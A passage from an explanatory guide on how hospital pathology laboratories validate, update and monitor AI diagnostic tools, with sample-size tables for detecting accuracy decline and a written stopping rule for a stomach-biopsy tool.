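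A laboratory should therefore have a written policy even if it buys no AI product. The policy could allow assistants for literature searches and for editing text without patient details, and forbid asking them diagnostic questions about patients' slides outside an approved study. Some staff are probably asking such questions already, and without a policy they have no guidance.

### Local sign-off and the 60-case rule

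The College of American Pathologists, a professional body that also accredits laboratories, recommends at least 60 cases and about 95% agreement before a laboratory goes digital. Sevim and colleagues explain that the rule concerns whether a pathologist reaches the same diagnosis from a scan as from the glass slide, but vendors sometimes apply its numbers to AI.

The rule would be a very poor test of an AI tool. In the stomach biopsy example, 60 consecutive patients would include about three with cancer, so software that always answered "no" would reach 95% agreement while missing every cancer.

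The recommendation statement by Silberman and colleagues is more relevant to AI and allows a lighter review for a product that has already been validated. US laboratory rules make a similar distinction for tests in general. A laboratory that uses an authorized test as labeled must confirm that it can reproduce the manufacturer's results, while one that modifies the test must establish its accuracy itself.

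A hospital can easily modify a tool without noticing. The 2021 authorization of Paige Prostate covers its use on needle biopsies with routine stains, with one Philips scanner and Paige's own viewing software. If a hospital uses another scanner, or uses the tool on tissue from prostate surgery, the authorization no longer covers that use.

The laboratory director can sign once the following are on file:

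- the regulator's decision, with the authorized use and version next to the ones the hospital plans to use, and an explanation of any difference;
- the result of the local test, judged against the limits set beforehand;
- a record that every user has seen examples of the tool's mistakes, as well as its successes;
- a written procedure for days when the tool is down, including enough pathologists to manage without it;
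- a contract that requires notice before the vendor changes anything that could affect an answer;
- the monitoring plan, the name of the person who runs it and a date on which the approval expires.

An expiry date is useful because it forces someone to renew the approval. Without one, a tool tends to stay in use because nobody has decided to remove it.

### Updates and predetermined change control plans

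The FDA authorized version 2.1.501 of Paige Prostate, which the maker agreed to keep locked, so it doesn't learn from new cases. The premarket evidence is easier to rely on because hospitals run the same software that the FDA assessed.

A question-answering tool has more parts that can change. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the underlying model, prompts, retrieval method, guardrails and user interface. If another company supplies the model, that company may change it without the vendor's involvement. The hospital should ask for a fixed model version and how long the supplier will keep it available, because suppliers retire old versions.

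A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes each planned change, the test the new version must pass and the risks involved. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

So far, the published examples in pathology mostly concern equipment. PathAI's plan for its slide viewer, AISight Dx, covers additional displays, scanners, file formats and browsers, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *PathAI receives FDA clearance for AISight Dx platform for primary diagnosis*. In September 2025, PathAI used the plan to add two Roche scanners, as SelectScience's *PathAI extends AISight Dx compatibility across imaging platforms* (2025) reports. ArteraAI Prostate, which predicts the course of prostate cancer, has a similar plan for scanners.

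Such a plan is much harder to write for a new language model, because the change can affect every answer. A plan that promised "equal or better accuracy" would allow a version that raises fewer false alarms but misses more cancers, so a useful plan would set a separate limit for each kind of error. Even then, the maker tests on its own cases, so the hospital should run a local check before switching.

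### Rerun a hidden test set at every update

For this check, the hospital needs a set of cases that the vendor has never seen, separate from those in the acceptance test. The set could include cases from 300 patients with cancer and 300 without. Staff run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any update, and then run the new version once.

Which answers changed matters more than the change in overall accuracy. Suppose the new version corrects 14 wrong answers but gets 11 wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises by half a percentage point, but if eight of the 11 new errors are missed cancers, the hospital should refuse the update.

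The vendor should learn only whether the version passed, so it can't fit the next version to these cases. The set also goes out of date as treatments, stains and disease names change, so the hospital should replace part of it every year.

A cloud-based tool may change without notice, so a smaller test set is worth running every week. Innolitics suggests running tests every night, which is feasible for software that costs little per case.

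However, retesting the tool on old image files can't reveal problems in the laboratory. If a new batch of dye makes slides paler or a scanner drifts out of focus, the stored images stay the same, so the tool still passes. To catch these problems, staff can rescan a few dozen reference slides each month and compare the tool's answers. They also need to check its answers for current patients.

### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

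Suppose the tool used to be right for 95% of patients and is now right for 90%. Each month, a second pathologist who hasn't seen the tool's answers reads a random sample of cases. The laboratory raises an alarm if the tool was wrong too often in that sample.

With 250 cases, the tool should make about 12 or 13 mistakes at 95% accuracy and 25 at 90%. An alarm at 21 mistakes separates the two fairly well. Smaller samples do so less reliably:

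| Cases checked per month | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a month (accuracy still 95%) | Chance of an alarm in a month (accuracy now 90%) | Time needed for about an 80% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 wrong | 1.2% | 23% | 6 months |
| 100 | 11 wrong | 1.1% | 42% | 3 months |
| 150 | 15 wrong | 0.8% | 54% | 2 months |
| 250 | 21 wrong | 1.5% | 83% | 1 month |

A more sensitive alarm would detect the decline sooner but raise more false alarms. If each month had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the laboratory would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

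The hospital in this example takes stomach biopsies from about 333 patients a month, so checking 250 would mean reading three quarters of the cases twice. At five minutes per patient, that would take a pathologist about 21 hours a month. Checking 100 would take about eight hours, but the hospital would probably take longer to notice the decline. A reasonable compromise is to check 250 a month for the first few months and after every update, and 100 a month at other times.

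Missed cancers barely affect overall accuracy because so few patients have cancer. If the tool suddenly began missing half of the cancers, its accuracy would fall by only 2.5 percentage points. The laboratory should therefore also check every patient whose signed report records a cancer, about 17 a month, and count how often the tool answered "no", which requires no second reading.

Two such answers in one month would be a sensible threshold for an alarm. A tool with a true miss rate of 1% would trigger the alarm in about 1% of months, and a tool with a miss rate of 10% would trigger it in about half. Only the random second readings can reveal cancers that both the tool and the pathologist missed.

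There is no settled standard for any of this. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, according to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### Logs and a stopping rule

The laboratory should store every question, image region and answer with the version number, the time and the final diagnosis. An override occurs when the pathologist signs a different answer from the tool's. More frequent overrides may mean that the tool is getting worse, while fewer may mean that it has improved or that pathologists have stopped questioning it. The second readings can help to tell which, because they show whether the tool's accuracy has changed.

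An error log should have a lower threshold than a formal incident report and include mistakes that a pathologist caught in time, since the next person may miss them. When a device may have caused a death or serious injury, US hospitals also have to notify the manufacturer, and they have to report deaths to the FDA as well. A general assistant that isn't sold as a medical device may have no such reporting channel, which is another reason not to use it for diagnosis.

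The hospital should write the stopping rule before the tool goes live, because by the time something goes wrong, people will have come to depend on it. For the stomach biopsies, it might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The version or prompt changes without notice | Hide the tool's answers until it passes the hidden test set |
| An update misses more than 3 of the 300 hidden cancers | Keep the old version |
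| At least 21 of 250 double-read cases are wrong | Hide the answers and look for the cause |
| The tool answers "no" for two confirmed cancers in a month | Hide the answers and review both cases within a day |
| A patient's signed report misses a cancer after the tool answered "no" | Correct the report, tell the treating doctor and stop the tool until a review ends |
| Overrides fall by half | Check whether pathologists still read every slide themselves |

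Any pathologist should be able to stop the tool without asking permission. Restarting it should require the laboratory director's signature, after someone has found the cause of the problem and tested the repair on new cases. The tool can keep running silently during the investigation, so the laboratory can collect evidence without showing pathologists answers that may be wrong.

Stopping the tool doesn't help patients who already have a wrong report. The laboratory should review the patients since the last check that the tool clearly passed, starting with those for whom both the tool and the pathologist answered "no". That means about 333 patients if the check was a month ago, or 4,000 if it was a year ago.
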